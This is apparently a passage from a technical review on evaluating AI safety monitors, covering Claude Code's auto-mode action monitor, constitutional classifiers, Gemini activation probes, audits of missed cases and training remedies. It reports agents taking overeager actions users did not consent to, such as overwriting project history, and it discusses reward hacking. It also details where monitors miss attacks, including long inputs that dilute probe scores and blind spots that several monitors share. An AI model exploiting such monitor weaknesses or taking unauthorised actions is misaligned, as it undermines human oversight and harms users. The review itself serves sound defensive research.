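| Reinforcement learning, one new harmless dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% | 85.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, seven new harmless datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

Much of what Huang and colleagues describe as a stepwise improvement looks like a shift in the model's threshold for calling a request harmful. Going from one new dataset to seven raised accuracy on harmless requests by 12 points and lowered it on harmful ones by almost as much. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, the four rows imply AUROCs of about 0.96, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97. On that assumption, the new datasets corrected the model's excessive caution without making it better at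 ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, and only the balanced version ranked them better than fine-tuning alone.

Huang and colleagues also had to change the reward. An early version counted keywords that the guard model's explanation shared with a reference explanation, so the model could score highly even if it labelled a request "harmful" and then argued that the request was harmless. They replaced this version with a language model that checks whether the label is right and whether the explanation agrees with it. Their test uses a language model to make much the same checks. If both judges miss the same kind of error, a guard model that learns to exploit this will score higher on both the training reward and the test, and the measured gap between them will stay small.

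## Evidence from monitors in use

Monitors in use read real traffic, and hardly any of it is labelled. Developers' reports therefore tend to combine a false alarm or refusal rate from real traffic with a miss rate from written or collected examples. The difference between these two rates is not a generalisation gap, and some of the monitors had no training to generalise from.

### Claude Code's auto mode

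Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a monitor decides in the user's place whether the agent may carry out an action such as running a shell command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt and no special training for the task. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage gives a one-token yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about the actions the first stage flagged.

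| Test set | Error | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full monitor's miss rate was three times as high on the real actions as on the synthetic ones, but the two sets test different skills. Posting a password to an outside server is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for, whereas an overeager action is wrong only if the user didn't agree to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. To show whether real cases are harder than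 synthetic ones of the same kind, the monitor would also have to be tested on synthetic overeager actions.

The real set is also small. The monitor missed about nine of 52 cases, or 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to decide how cautious the fast stage should be and to compare versions of the monitor that saw more or less of the transcript. The 17% may therefore be somewhat too low.

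Later tests used more cases, but the cases were staged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The monitor's 11% miss rate has a margin of error of only about two points, but it was measured on commands chosen for being obviously dangerous.

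Apollo Research then inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which revised the monitor mainly by giving it more information about the environment. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the revised monitor caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. This is good evidence that the revision helped with new attacks of the same kind. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but these figures combine the shared and unseen attacks, so they don't show how much better the monitor did on attacks its developers had studied. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

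### Classifiers trained on synthetic conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Anthropic did train, using synthetic data. They screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they look for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by an agent.

The researchers set the thresholds of two early systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A later system refused 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an earlier version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra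 refusals.

Refusing less real traffic than expected is good for users, but it doesn't show that the monitors detect harm well. The refusal rate may be lower because Anthropic's users ask fewer questions about dangerous chemistry than the people in WildChat did, or because the monitors give lower scores to everything in Anthropic's traffic. In the second case, they would also miss more of the harmful conversations.

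Cunningham and colleagues measured misses only on conversations in which recruited testers tried to obtain harmful answers. One test set had about 7,000 of these, all from testers whose conversations were not in the training data. That split is stricter than a random one, but people paid to find weaknesses probably behave differently from real misusers, so the miss rate on real traffic could be higher or lower. The researchers also warn, from experience rather than measurement, that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on limited test cases.

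### Probes for Gemini

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Running one takes very little computation because the monitored model has already done most of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, none of them very long. To make long test inputs, they inserted harmful requests into large collections of code, using a process that produced benign inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

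| Monitor | Misses: short attacks | Misses: long attacks | False alarms: long benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The averaging probe fails because a 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token input. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the surrounding code still outweighed most of the attacks. The third probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it.

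Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, an input with 1,000 windows would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and an input with 900,000 windows would trigger one 59% of the time. One of the other probes that use a maximum caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long benign inputs.

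The training data were an important cause of the attention probe's failure. When the researchers included long inputs in its training, it missed only 1.3% of long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not trained for the task, did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, so the long attacks were recognisable. But Flash-Lite, also untrained for the task, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. A monitor can therefore do badly on long inputs without having overfit to short ones, as in the controlled experiments on transcript length.

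The attention probe's threshold may also have been part of the problem, since the researchers chose it on other data and applied it unchanged. The probe flagged no long benign inputs, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more attacks without many false alarms. The test set was also fairly small. The table's miss rates for long attacks match whole numbers out of 231, which would mean the selected probe missed seven.

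For ordinary traffic, Kramár and colleagues also trained on requests from one Google product and tested on coding requests from another. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of those coding requests. Without a matching rate for the original product, it isn't clear whether changing the source made any difference. The work informed probes that now run in Gemini, but these error rates come from test sets, not live use.

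Detecting harmful requests is also a different task from detecting an agent's misbehaviour. In a laboratory study, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tried to predict an agent's next action in a simulated household with added ways of gaming the score. They used a detector trained to recognise the activations of models fine-tuned to reward hack. Its signal alone predicted bad actions of all kinds with an AUROC of 0.565, barely better than chance. Adding the model's uncertainty and information about the situation raised this to 0.667. The signal was better at predicting explicit attempts to game the score, with an AUROC of 0.769, but there were only 184 of these. Predicting an action is presumably harder than judging a completed one, so such a detector might do better as an ordinary monitor than these figures suggest.

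### Why developers rarely know the miss rate

False alarms are relatively easy to measure in use. Reviewers can read the flagged transcripts, and because nearly all traffic is benign, a monitor that flags 0.05% of it can't have a false alarm rate much above 0.05%. Missed cases are harder to measure because they are in the other 99.95%, which people seldom read.

User feedback also fails to show what a monitor misses. OpenAI trained a model to review code and runs it on every change that its engineers propose. It accepts that the reviewer will find somewhat fewer bugs so that it makes fewer wrong or trivial comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive. But developers react only to the comments the reviewer makes, so their reactions don't reflect the bugs it misses. If it commented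 only on the most obvious bugs, the reactions could improve while it missed more.

Counting how often a monitor intervenes doesn't help much either, because the count includes false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one company using auto mode included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session in which the monitor checks 26 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming they occur independently.

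A developer can look for misses directly by auditing a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 and find no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour among unflagged transcripts is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. In 100,000 unflagged transcripts, that still allows up to about 300 missed cases.

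This limit barely constrains the miss rate. If the monitor has caught nine real cases, the audit is compatible with miss rates from 0% (no misses) to 97% (300 misses). Ruling out ten or more missed cases with the same confidence would require a clean audit of about 25,900 of the 100,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than 4,300 hours.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise all the misbehaviour they read. If they notice only half of it, the limit doubles to about 600 cases. Reviewers may find more misses per hour by reading the unflagged transcripts with the highest scores, but only those the monitor nearly caught. A monitor that has never learned to recognise some kind of sabotage could give it the lowest possible score.

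### Combining field data with experiments

Comparisons between groups of real sessions need similar care. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions also depend on how often each group gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 6.3 harmful ones per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

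An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what differs between the groups. Kramár and colleagues retrained the same kind of attention probe with long inputs, so they could attribute much of the original probe's failure to its training data. Real traffic couldn't have shown this so clearly, because a company's agents, users and monitors tend to change at the same time. But an experiment can only test the cases its designers thought to include. Although Anthropic's 52 real actions are too few to measure a miss rate precisely, they revealed errors about consent that a test made up of obvious data leaks would not have revealed.

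A developer can estimate the benefit of training on real traffic by running the trained and untrained monitors side by side and having people check everything either one flags. Suppose the trained monitor finds 40 real cases and the untrained one finds 30, with 24 in common. The trained monitor caught 24 of the 30 cases the untrained one found (80%), while the untrained monitor caught 24 of the 40 cases the trained one found (60%). This comparison doesn't require anyone to label the unflagged traffic.

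If the two monitors' misses were independent, the overlap would also give an estimate of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 cases in total. Together they found 46, so about four would remain. But two versions of the same model probably miss many of the same cases, which makes this estimate too low. Pairing a language-model monitor with a probe might work better. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the testers' conversations, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two such classifiers.

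## Remedies and how well they have been tested

Researchers have tested few of the standard remedies on monitors, so most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, text classifiers and reward models. The remedies also act on different parts of the gap. More varied training data is meant to keep a monitor from learning shortcuts, while sealing the test set is meant to keep developers from tuning the monitor to test scores they have seen repeatedly, so neither can replace the other.

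### Choosing between versions of a monitor

Trying fewer versions takes no extra work but removes only a small part of the gap, because luck adds little to the best score unless the test set is very small. Storf and colleagues found that optimisation beyond a simple search rarely improved the prompts they tested, which is a better reason to stop early. They recommend collecting prompts from several frontier models and human experts, scoring them on synthetic data and keeping the best.

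When training changes the weights, the developer also has to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the monitor saved during the run. In the invented run below, the developer keeps two sources out of training. The developer uses source A to choose the checkpoint and leaves source B unused until the end, then scores the untrained monitor, the chosen checkpoint and the last checkpoint on source B.

| Step | Accuracy in training | Source A | Source B |
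|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.77 | – |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.81 | – |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Choosing the checkpoint by training score gives step 400, which is slightly worse than the untrained monitor on source B. Choosing by source A gives step 200, which is five points better than the untrained monitor. With 500 trajectories in source A, the difference between steps 200 and 300 is well within the margin of error, so either would be a reasonable choice. The 0.82 is also slightly inflated because it was the highest of several scores, which is why the developer needs source B.

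The largest test of choosing models this way used image classifiers, with discouraging results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020; *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) used seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They hid one domain, trained on the others with 20 different settings, and compared ways of choosing among the 20 models. Average accuracy on the hidden domain was 67.0% when they chose models by accuracy on fresh images from the training domains, and 63.8% when they chose by accuracy on training domains left out in turn.

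Most of that difference comes from one artificial dataset, in which the relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain. On the other six, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%, so choosing on left-out domains did little harm on ordinary data, but it didn't help either. One plausible reason is that each trial model trains on one domain fewer than the final model. The experiment tested ways of choosing training settings rather than a stopping point, so it is only indirect evidence about early stopping.

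Quan and colleagues used the last checkpoint of every fine-tuning run, so their results don't show whether stopping sooner would have prevented the drop on School of Reward Hacks. Scoring checkpoints from such a run on a second left-out source would be an easy way to find out. The main drawback of the method is that the developer can't train on the labelled source that is left out, which is a serious loss when there are only six.

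### Reusing a held-out set

A sealed test set gives an unbiased score only the first time it is used, and most projects need to test more than once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much repeated use can inflate the score. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label agreed in both sets, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored more than 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

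One remedy puts a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out set. When the developer submits a monitor, the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training accuracy, which the developer already knows. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy results, it stops returning results altogether.

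The program also adds noise to the threshold. If the threshold were exact, a developer could submit a series of slightly different monitors, see where the answer switched, and work out the held-out score to within about one trajectory. Replacing one of *n* held-out trajectories shifts the accuracy by at most 1/*n*, and with noise, a shift that small barely changes the probability of any answer. The answers reveal very little about individual trajectories, so neither a developer nor an automatic optimiser can fit a monitor to their chance features. In the coin-flip experiment, with a threshold of 0.04, the program kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

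The formal guarantee requires far too much data for monitoring. If a developer wants 100 answers within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the constants in the proof require about 14 million held-out trajectories. Testing 100 monitors fixed in advance would require only about 415. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment used much less noise than the proof requires.

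A held-out set from a new source can also use up the budget. If every monitor scores 12 points lower on it than in training, the difference exceeds the threshold for nearly every question, and each of those questions draws on the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training set, so a developer could take it from a second sample of the new source. That sample would also need labels.

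The paper's second method, which gives only yes-or-no answers, looks more practical for small sets. A developer might ask up to 20 times whether a monitor meets a target on the held-out set, and agree to stop after two failures. Only 211 sequences of answers are possible, so the answers can lead the developer to at most 211 different final monitors. The formula for a fixed list of candidates then gives a margin of 0.067 on 1,000 trajectories, compared with 0.043 for a single look. The paper's experiments use simulated data, so only the mathematics supports using either method for monitors. Both methods protect only against fitting the held-out set, and neither improves a monitor on sources that the set doesn't represent.

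### Changing the training data

More data from the same generator quickly stops helping. Storf and colleagues scored monitors on growing subsets of their synthetic data and found that the ranking of prompts largely stopped changing by about 1,000 trajectories. Adding a different kind of data can still help, as mixing cyberattack conversations with agent transcripts did. Of the data remedies, adding different data has the best direct evidence on monitors, but it isn't reliable. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, adding sources improved detection of specification gaming only slightly.

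Paraphrasing training examples or changing their style takes less work than adding new sources. Storf and colleagues suggest both for their synthetic data but did not test them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as removing features, since a model can't rely on a feature that varies at random. Augmentation works only if the developer happens to vary the feature the model was using as a shortcut.

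How the developer varies the shortcut also matters. In the earlier example, a phrase appeared in 95% of bad training transcripts and 5% of benign ones, while a genuine sign of misbehaviour appeared in 80% and 20%. Suppose the developer rewrites a random half of the closing messages so that they never contain the phrase. It now appears in 47.5% of bad transcripts and 2.5% of benign ones, so its presence still multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 19. If a coin flip instead decides whether each rewritten message contains the phrase, the shares become 72.5% and 27.5%. The phrase then multiplies the odds by only 2.6, compared with 4 for the genuine sign, so the best monitor relies on the genuine sign when the two conflict.

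Paraphrasing can also change the correct label. A paraphrase of the user's request might omit the words that authorised an administrator account, which would turn a benign transcript into a bad one. Tool calls and their results are even harder to rewrite without making the transcript inconsistent.

Developers can also delete the part of the transcript that contains the misleading cue. Quan and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning before showing transcripts to untrained monitors. This raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of the stronger Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. The reasoning apparently distracted the weaker model but helped the stronger one, so developers would have to test this change on each monitor.

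Matched pairs, in which each task appears once with good behaviour and once with bad, stop a monitor from predicting the label from the task alone. Natural data rarely come in pairs, so Quan and colleagues matched 286 bad runs in METR's dataset with 286 benign ones. They preferred a benign run with the same task and agent model, then one from the same family of tasks, then any reviewed normal run. They acknowledge that matched runs can still differ in style. Training one monitor on paired data and another on the same amount of unpaired data would test pairing directly.

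### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a monitor can neglect a small group of transcripts. Worst-group training lowers the highest loss in any group instead:

minimise over *θ*: max over *g* of *L*_*g*(*θ*), where *L*_*g*(*θ*) = (1/*n*_*g*) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*_*i*, *y*_*i*)

Here *θ* stands for the monitor's weights, *n*_*g* is the number of transcripts in group *g*, and the sum adds the loss ℓ over that group's transcripts *x*_*i* and their labels *y*_*i*. Suppose three groups have 5,000, 4,000 and 100 transcripts and average losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. Halving the loss on the smallest group lowers the overall average by only 0.003, but the worst-group objective falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

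The best evidence comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), in which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on data with known shortcuts. In the text task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions in the data often contain words such as "never", so the researchers grouped examples by the correct answer and by whether such words appear.

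| Training on the text task | Average in test | Worst group in training | Worst group in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard length | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group, standard length | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Neither change helped much alone. With standard-length training, the model fits nearly every example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the worst-group objective has nothing to correct. Stopping early leaves errors in training, and the worst-group objective then keeps them from concentrating in one group. The resulting model had a much lower training score but did better on the test. On one of the image tasks, early stopping with ordinary training reduced the worst group's test accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. Early stopping with the worst-group objective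 gave 86.0%.

For a monitor, whether the method worked would depend on how the transcripts were grouped. In the phrase example, a monitor that follows the phrase misclassifies every bad transcript that lacks it. If these transcripts form a group, worst-group training favours the genuine sign, which is right 80% of the time in all four combinations of label and phrase. But the developer must already know about the phrase to define this group. If the groups are just the sources, and the phrase predicts the label in every source, worst-group training does not remove the shortcut.

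Grouping by source also doesn't guarantee anything about a new source, because the objective covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used training domains as groups and tested on a hidden domain, worst-group training averaged 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. If one group has especially noisy labels, a model may also overfit to the noise, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Monitoring sources differ a lot in label quality, so the "worst" source may be the one with the worst labels.

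Small groups also tend to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest in one of their image classifiers. They therefore tried adding *C*/√*n*_*g* to each group's loss, where *n*_*g* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. With *C* = 1, the loss rises by 0.10 for a source of 100 transcripts and by 0.01 for one of 10,000, so training gives more weight to the small source. The method requires tuning *C* and labeling every training transcript by group. It also lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points in their early-stopping experiments.

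### Specialised methods and well-tuned ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods to make classifiers work on new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training. They trained 45,900 networks in total, giving every method the same network architecture, data and number of tuning attempts. With settings chosen on the training domains, the best specialised method averaged 67.2% accuracy and ordinary training averaged 67.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also beat the published results of more elaborate methods with ordinary training, probably because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and more careful tuning.

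Those experiments used image networks that are now old, so their ranking of methods is weak evidence about how the methods would rank on language models. New methods still need to be compared with a well-tuned baseline. Martin and Roger found that the learning rate mattered a good deal when they fine-tuned monitors, so a new method could easily appear better just because the baseline was trained with a poor learning rate.

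Later work has applied worst-case training to language models, with mixed evidence that it helps. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), worst-case training raised a 2-billion-parameter reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 71.7 to 74.6. The score on one of the test's 23 subsets rose from 47.7 to 71.1, while the unweighted average of the other 22 fell slightly. Reward models resemble monitors in that both read and score text, but this result is only weak evidence that worst-case training would improve a monitor broadly.

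*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) removes the need for fixed group labels. It groups problems by how often the model currently solves them, regroups them as the model improves, and shifts the training budget between groups. After 300 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model, over 80% of that budget went to groups with less than 20% of the data. A similar scheme for monitors could direct more samples to transcripts that the monitor nearly always misjudges, which otherwise provide little learning signal. It might also direct much of the budget to mislabelled transcripts, since they look difficult too.

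### Several scorers, penalties and uncertainty

An ensemble combines the scores of several monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of bad transcripts, and the developer flags a transcript when at least two of them flag it. If their misses are independent, the ensemble misses 10.4% of bad transcripts. With five monitors and a threshold of three, it misses 5.8%.

Now suppose all the monitors learned the same shortcut and therefore miss the same 15% of bad transcripts. Their other misses are independent and bring each monitor's total to 20%. The ensemble of three then misses 15.8%, and adding more members cannot bring the rate below 15%. Training each member from a different random seed removes errors due to chance in training, but all the members still learn from the same data. Members with different training sources, base models or inputs are more likely to have different weaknesses.

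Sampling the same monitor several times is the easiest kind of ensemble to build. Martin and Roger found that combining several reasoned responses per transcript improved their monitors' scores. It may help less with frontier models, since Storf and colleagues found that the variation between samples was small compared with the uncertainty from their choice of test trajectories. In reward modelling, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024, cited in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025) conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

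A developer can also use disagreement within the ensemble as a measure of uncertainty and send disputed transcripts to human reviewers. This also misses errors that the monitors share. If three monitors give a bad transcript probabilities of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 of being bad, they agree closely, so it isn't sent to a reviewer even though all three are wrong. Rewards based on proper scoring rules make a single monitor's stated probabilities better calibrated, but only for data like its training data.

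Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to limit how strongly training optimises the reward. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, and is subtracted from the reward. For a monitor that gives one-token verdicts, moving the probability of misbehaviour from 0.30 to 0.95 gives a divergence of 0.96, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives only 0.02. The penalty is therefore largest on transcripts where training reverses a verdict, whether the new verdict comes from better judgement or from a shortcut. It is a sensible precaution if the starting monitor is already good, but it also restricts the corrections that training was meant to make.

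Penalties on the size of the weights have a similarly mixed record. Sagawa and colleagues found that, on one image task, a penalty 10,000 times the usual strength raised the worst group's test accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% with worst-group training, but lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3% with ordinary training. Stronger penalties gave their text classifier similar or worse results. For monitors, a small learning rate or a short run may be a simpler way to limit overfitting.

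### Keeping the test set current

Agents, tools and kinds of misbehaviour change, so a test set becomes less representative even if nobody overfits to it. Developers can add cases from incidents and audits, but they need to keep the old set as well. In this invented example, a developer retrains a monitor and collects new cases at the same time:

| | Old test set | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 0.92 | 0.71 |
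| New monitor | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The full table shows that the new cases are harder and that the new monitor handles them much better than the old one. A developer who replaced the old set would see only the fall in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.84 and might conclude that retraining had failed.

Combining the two sets into one score causes the same confusion. Quan and colleagues added two datasets to their benchmark after finishing their experiments, which increased its free-form section from 4,151 rows to 24,528, but they left the additions out of their analysis. Had they included them, the score of a monitor with an accuracy of 0.95 on the original rows and 0.70 on the new ones would have dropped from 0.95 to about 0.74, though the monitor itself had not changed.

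New test cases can also favour the new monitor unfairly. If the developer adds only incidents that the old monitor missed, the old monitor scores zero on them by construction, and almost any other monitor looks like an improvement. Random audits avoid this bias but find few bad transcripts for the hours they take. When cases come from known misses, the developer should also check what the new monitor misses among cases the old one caught. Anthropic did this when it revised Claude Code's auto mode, using attacks it had kept out of the revision. If the developer adds an incident to the training data, it has to remove that incident and its close variants from the test set.

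### A specialised monitor or a strong general model

Developers disagree about whether to train a monitor or write a good prompt for the strongest general model. The case for training is strongest when a company has many labelled transcripts that closely resemble its traffic. Quan and colleagues' fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter monitor had an AUROC of 0.997 on new prompts from sources it had seen in training. The best prompted model they tested had an AUROC of 0.962 on a larger selection from the same sources. Martin and Roger also argue that prompted classifiers lack some of the performance and robustness that fine-tuning can add.

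A small monitor is also much cheaper to run, mostly because of its size. Suppose a transcript has 20,000 tokens, a reasoning monitor writes 1,000 tokens about it, and each written token costs five times as much as one read. Running the monitor then costs as much as reading 25,000 tokens. If it answered with one token instead, the cost would fall by only about a fifth, so most of the saving must come from using a smaller model or a probe.

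Prompting is most useful when the traffic differs from any labelled data. Prompted models don't need labelled transcripts for training, and a change of policy requires only a new prompt. They can also improve when a stronger model comes out. The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter monitor ranked transcripts less well than two prompted commercial models on the sources left out of its training. But prompted models also did worse on unfamiliar material. At a fixed threshold, the four strongest with complete results caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the misbehaviour in the long agent runs than in the other sources.

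A common compromise is to have a small monitor read everything and pass the most suspicious transcripts to a strong one. If the strong monitor costs 20 times as much per transcript and reads 5% of them, the combination costs a tenth as much as using the strong monitor throughout. However, the strong monitor can't flag a transcript that the small one doesn't pass on. Quan and colleagues found a related weakness when one model selected suspicious excerpts and another judged them. AUROC was 0.958 with Qwen Flash in both roles but fell to 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts. Also sending the strong monitor a random 1% of the remaining transcripts would add about a tenth to the cost of the combination and could reveal what the small monitor tends to miss.

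Comparisons between a small trained monitor and a large prompted one mix the effect of training with the effect of size. Martin and Roger compared monitors with the same base model and found that classification training helped at all three sizes, up to 235 billion parameters. Most of the benefit remained after a much longer course of instruction training, which made the monitor responsive to its prompt again. A company that trains its own frontier model could therefore include labelled monitoring examples in that training and still steer the model with a prompt. Outside developers have less choice, because the fine-tuning services for the frontier models that Storf and colleagues used reject training data about scheming.
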